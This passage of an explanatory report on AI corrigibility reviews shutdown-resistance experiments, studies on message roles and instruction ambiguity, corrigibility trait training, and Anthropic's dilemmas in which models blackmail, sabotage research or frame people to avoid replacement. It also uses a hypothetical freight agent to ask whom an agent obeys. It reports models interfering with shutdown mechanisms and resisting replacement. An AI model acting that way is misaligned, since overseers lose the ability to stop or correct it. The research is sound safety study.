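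The most direct check would be to repeat Wang and colleagues' two-column test before and after reinforcement. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) studies a related question with a suitably strict design, keeping the text identical and changing only the role tag around it. Likewise, the freight company would keep Pike's order and signature identical and change only the register, which would list her as the current operator in one column and a former operator in the other. If the agent is learning her role, the gap between the two acceptance rates should be wider after reinforcement. If it accepts fewer orders in both columns, training has made it suspicious of stop orders in general.

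## Whether deference holds when the wording, channel or setting changes

Most of the experiments on message roles used harmless tasks, such as formatting rules and password games. Shutdown experiments are closer to a correction event, because researchers tell a model to let itself be turned off. These experiments have varied how and where the instruction is given, but so far not who gives it. Their results are therefore evidence about whether deference depends on wording or channel, but only indirect evidence about whether it depends on the corrector's role.

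### Shutdown orders in different words

In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen language models. Each model had a simple task and a shutdown mechanism in its environment that could stop it from finishing. Several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with the mechanism to complete the task. Even when explicitly instructed not to, some did so in up to 97 percent of trials. Newer models have since replaced these and may behave differently.

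How often the models resisted shutdown depended on how strongly and clearly the prompt told them to allow it. They were also consistently less likely to obey this instruction when it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message, which is the opposite of what developers intend.

In earlier experiments by the same team, from 2025, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs when it had no instructions to allow it. Codex-mini, an OpenAI coding model, did so in 47 percent of runs despite instructions to accept shutdown with the task unfinished. When the team changed the prompt to refer to shutting down "the machine" instead of the model itself, o3 resisted less often, but the other models did not. A warning that the model would never run again made every model the team tried it on resist substantially more.

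### Whether unclear orders explain the resistance

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* argues that the models were confused about priorities. The user had asked them to finish maths problems and to accept shutdown, but had not said which mattered more.

To test this, they built a similar environment and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each of several conditions. They counted a run as compliant only if the model went along with the shutdown immediately. A model that looked around before complying counted as a failure, so these rates are not comparable with those from the original experiments, which counted only successful sabotage.

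| Condition | Complied immediately |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Instruction to allow shutdown, with priority over all others | 100% |
| Same priority, and a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| No stated priority, but shutdown comes after the task is finished | 100% |

The two prompts that stated the priority also worked on o3 and o4-mini, which made no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 runs.

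Gemini's written reasoning supports the explanation. Whenever it failed to comply in the second condition, it wrote that it had to finish its main task or at least save its work. In 89 percent of those failures, or about 14 in every 100 runs, it also questioned whether the shutdown notice was part of the real challenge. A model that interprets the situation as a puzzle may not recognize the notice as a correction from anyone.

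Stating the priority explains only part of the rise from 84 to 100 percent. The researchers had noticed that the model sometimes stopped responding because it thought this was how to accept a shutdown, so the new prompt also explained what to do. Some of the earlier failures were therefore probably attempts to obey.

The original team had already tried to remove the ambiguity. One of its prompts put shutdown above any other instruction, and OpenAI's reasoning models still often interfered. When Google DeepMind tested the team's clearer prompts in its own environment, they reduced resistance less than DeepMind's prompt did. The company took this as further evidence that models are sensitive to wording. But if the prompts all state the priority plainly, ambiguity about priority cannot explain why DeepMind's works better. Its extra explanation of how to comply might account for the difference.

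The two teams also disagree about self-preservation, perhaps because they tested it at different levels of compliance. Suppose a model complies with probability σ(s), as in the earlier examples, and a threat of permanent deletion lowers s by 1. A model that complied 84 percent of the time would comply 66 percent of the time under the threat. If clear instructions had already raised s to 8, the same threat would increase failures from about 0.3 to 0.9 per thousand runs, a change that would be easy to miss in a test of 1,000 runs. Google DeepMind accepts that its results do not rule out a mild preference for self-preservation.

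One critic objected that the model had still worked out that shutdown would stop it from finishing, and had merely given more weight to an explicit order. Developers can't write such an order for every conflict an agent will meet. The objection also limits the 100 percent figure as evidence of deference values. The figure shows that the models follow a clear instruction in the prompt, but a freight agent with a deference value should stop for Helen Pike even if the prompt lacks that instruction.

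### A shortcut or a sensible reading

Rewording an order can change its meaning as well as its tone. "Allow shutdown" and "allow shutdown even if it means abandoning the task" are different orders, and an agent that defers to the corrector's role could reasonably respond to them differently. Putting "YOU MUST" in capitals changes only the order's tone. If the capitals alone make an agent comply, its deference depends at least partly on tone.

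The 2025 experiments included prompts that stated shutdown as a logical condition and prompts that emphasised it. One reader of the results thought the logical condition had helped slightly more, which would be weak evidence that the agent responds to the order's meaning. A better test would use many paraphrases of each order and ask people which ones mean the same thing. The agent would be responding to meaning if its compliance changed only when the meaning did, and to surface wording if compliance varied widely among paraphrases with the same meaning.

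The system-prompt result is harder to explain as a sensible reading of the instruction, because the same instruction should have more authority in a higher-ranked channel. The result fits the finding of Geng and colleagues that older models gave little weight to where an instruction came from. But moving an instruction also changes its position in the text and its distance from the task. Researchers could separate the effect of the channel's rank from the effect of order by placing the task and the shutdown instruction in different messages.

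| Task is in | Shutdown instruction is in | Model that obeys the higher rank | Model that obeys the later message |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | User message | Finishes the task | Allows shutdown |
| User message | System prompt | Allows shutdown | Finishes the task |

The source of the shutdown notice matters too. In Google DeepMind's version, the model read the notice in a tool's output. A model that followed OpenAI's rules on tool outputs could treat an unexpected notice as information rather than an instruction, so the 7 percent figure is poor evidence of defiance. When the user's message instructed the model to allow shutdown, this gave the notice authority, and compliance rose to 84 percent. An agent that tracks granted authority would behave this way, but so would one that simply does what the user's message tells it.

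A commenter on the 2025 results suggested that the models may have been responding to an imagined grader, because reasoning models act as though someone will score the current task when it ends. The commenter rewrote the prompt so that, once a shutdown notice arrived, only shutting down would earn points. With that prompt, adding the warning about never running again made no appreciable difference. This is some evidence against a general drive to survive, but weaker evidence for an imagined grader, because the new prompt also made the priority clear, and Google DeepMind's explanation predicts the same result. The commenter had also refined the prompt on two of the models tested.

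### Rewarding correction along with other traits

These experiments all changed the prompt without changing the model. Training might make acceptance of correction hold across more settings, and OpenAI has tested a version of this. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model on fifteen traits, including corrigibility. They defined corrigibility to include staying steerable, asking what people intend, accepting correction or shutdown, and not protecting the model's own goals.

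Conversations designed around the traits made up 5 percent of the training data, and ordinary reinforcement learning tasks made up the rest. A comparison model received the same amount of training on ordinary tasks alone. In new conversations that tested corrigibility, the model trained on the traits scored 0.468 and the comparison model scored 0.264. The model trained on the traits also refused more often, 10 percent of the time against 5.9 percent, but the difference in scores was just as large in conversations where neither model refused.

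The training affected much more than the traits it targeted. The trained model did better on 44 of 53 tests of honesty, cheating, safety and related areas, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. It did significantly worse on three. In another experiment, the trait data came only from health conversations, but the model still improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health.

A control experiment showed that the gains depended on what the graders rewarded. When Jagadeesh and colleagues used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, the model did not improve significantly on any of the ten representative tests they checked. Likewise, the freight company should not expect its agent to learn whom to obey from training conversations that contain both operators and impostors unless the reward depends on which of them it obeys.

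The corrigibility score alone doesn't show whom the model would obey, because it combines several behaviours and the experiment did not vary the corrector while keeping the message the same. A model that accepted correction from anyone who asked politely might score well.

The experiment did vary the role a prompt told the model to play. An instruction to act as a careless medical adviser cut the comparison model's average score on health tests from 0.395 to 0.144, but the trained model's only from 0.455 to 0.336. An instruction to act as a careful adviser helped both models about equally. The writer's authority was the same in both cases, so the trained model distinguished between the instructions by their content. This selectivity would help against an impostor who orders something obviously harmful, but not much against one who sends the usual stop order, as in case B.

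Jagadeesh and colleagues also retrained models to give bad medical advice. On a separate test of misaligned behaviour, the score fell by 0.08 for the model with trait training and by 0.36 for a model that had not yet had any reinforcement learning. The trait training may not explain the difference, since other reinforcement learning could also have produced it.

If trait training does make a model harder to retrain, that both helps and hurts corrigibility. Correcting a model can include modifying it, and a developer who has instilled the wrong trait needs the retraining to work. Jagadeesh and colleagues themselves warn against locking in undesired characters.

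### Training near the test and far from it

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, compares training that closely resembles a test with training that looks quite different. The test used fictional dilemmas in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. In some of them, the model would do so to avoid being replaced. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 percent of runs on average.

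The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts of similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well. Misbehaviour fell only to 15 percent. They then generated new responses with an added instruction to think carefully about ethics and established rules, and removed that instruction before training. These responses contained more explicit reasoning about right and wrong, and training on them reduced misbehaviour to about 3 percent. With nearly three times as much data, it fell to about 1 percent.

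But training on such dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits. Training on conversations in which a user faced the dilemma and the assistant gave advice matched the best result on the original test with a twenty-eighth of the data, and produced the best overall behaviour on the audits. The results depended heavily on the quality of the advice. When the team skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, misbehaviour on the original test was 19 percent.

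This gives the freight company a reason to test its agent on corrections very different from those in training. An agent trained on thousands of stop orders about delivery schedules could pass every new test about schedules and still resist when Pike wants to change its goals.

The training setting also matters. Kutasov and colleagues attribute much of the original misbehaviour to a gap in safety training. The training consisted almost entirely of chats without tools, while the dilemmas required the model to act through tools. Adding tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to the training chats made misbehaviour fall faster, even though the tools were of no use in those chats. Deference learned in conversation may similarly not carry over to an agent working alone on a schedule.

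Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, so its good behaviour depended partly on being called Claude. If deference works the same way, a company could weaken its agent's deference by giving the agent a brand name, even if nothing about the corrector changed.

These experiments provide only hints about who the model would defer to. The most effective instruction for generating transcripts was to leave final decisions to "humans", without specifying which ones. In one example after the advice training, however, the model accepted its own decommissioning partly because the chief executive and the chief technology officer had approved it. A model whose deference attached to the corrector's role should give that kind of reason. To find out whether the approval mattered, the team would have to remove it from the story and keep everything else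 the same.

Training on documents can also change a model's behaviour in situations the documents do not describe. Anthropic trained a model on texts about Claude's constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs, and the model's blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent. In related experiments, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning for harmlessness.

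OpenAI had less success with the fictional scenarios in its midtraining experiment. On most chat tests, a model trained on stories about well-behaved AIs scored about the same as one trained on stories about badly behaved AIs, and both scored at least as well as a model trained on neither. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have worked by drawing the model's attention to alignment in general. The stories of good behaviour did help more on the blackmail test, which threatens the model with replacement. The results may differ from Anthropic's because OpenAI's experiment included no later safety training, or because Anthropic's documents described the character of its own model.

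Kutasov and colleagues tried many variants of their datasets. The obvious approach, training on dilemmas like those in the test, was among those that generalised poorly. Developers can get training to generalise well by searching for data that works, but they should not expect good generalisation by default.

None of these studies trains a model to accept correction and then varies the corrector and the cues separately, so even the most encouraging results could come from models that defer to whoever sounds official. An agent could become more honest, refuse to blackmail anyone and accept every shutdown, and still obey Pike after she has handed over her post.

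### Shutdown resistance as a side effect

Later training on unrelated material can also change how a model responds to shutdown. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used automated searches to find training sets of about 150 examples each that look ordinary but change a model's behaviour in unexpected ways. One set included a request for a dinner menu for guests with different diets. After training on that set, a small model showed some resistance to shutdown in six of 80 test replies.

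The team then tested 540 sets for 18 side effects. The search had selected each set for one of these effects. Among the sets that produced their intended effect again, 71 percent also increased resistance to shutdown, whichever effect the search had targeted. An increase counted only if it was well beyond what random samples of ordinary training data caused.

The 71 percent figure does not apply to training data in general, because the search selected these sets for their side effects. The model, Qwen3-1.7B, is tiny by current standards. The test measured only the text of a single reply, such as an argument for a delay, and the model had no shutdown mechanism to interfere with. The behaviours the team studied often occurred at low rates even after training.

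Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues believe that the original model often answered questions about its shutdown with disclaimers or standard refusals, and that training on almost any of their datasets made it more likely to engage with those questions. If so, the training may have removed a habit that had kept the model from expressing resistance, without making it any more inclined to preserve itself. A tester could mistake such a habit for deference, since a model that gives a disclaimer whenever someone mentions shutdown looks compliant no matter who is asking. The freight company should therefore repeat cases A to D whenever it retrains its agent, even if the new data is all delivery paperwork.
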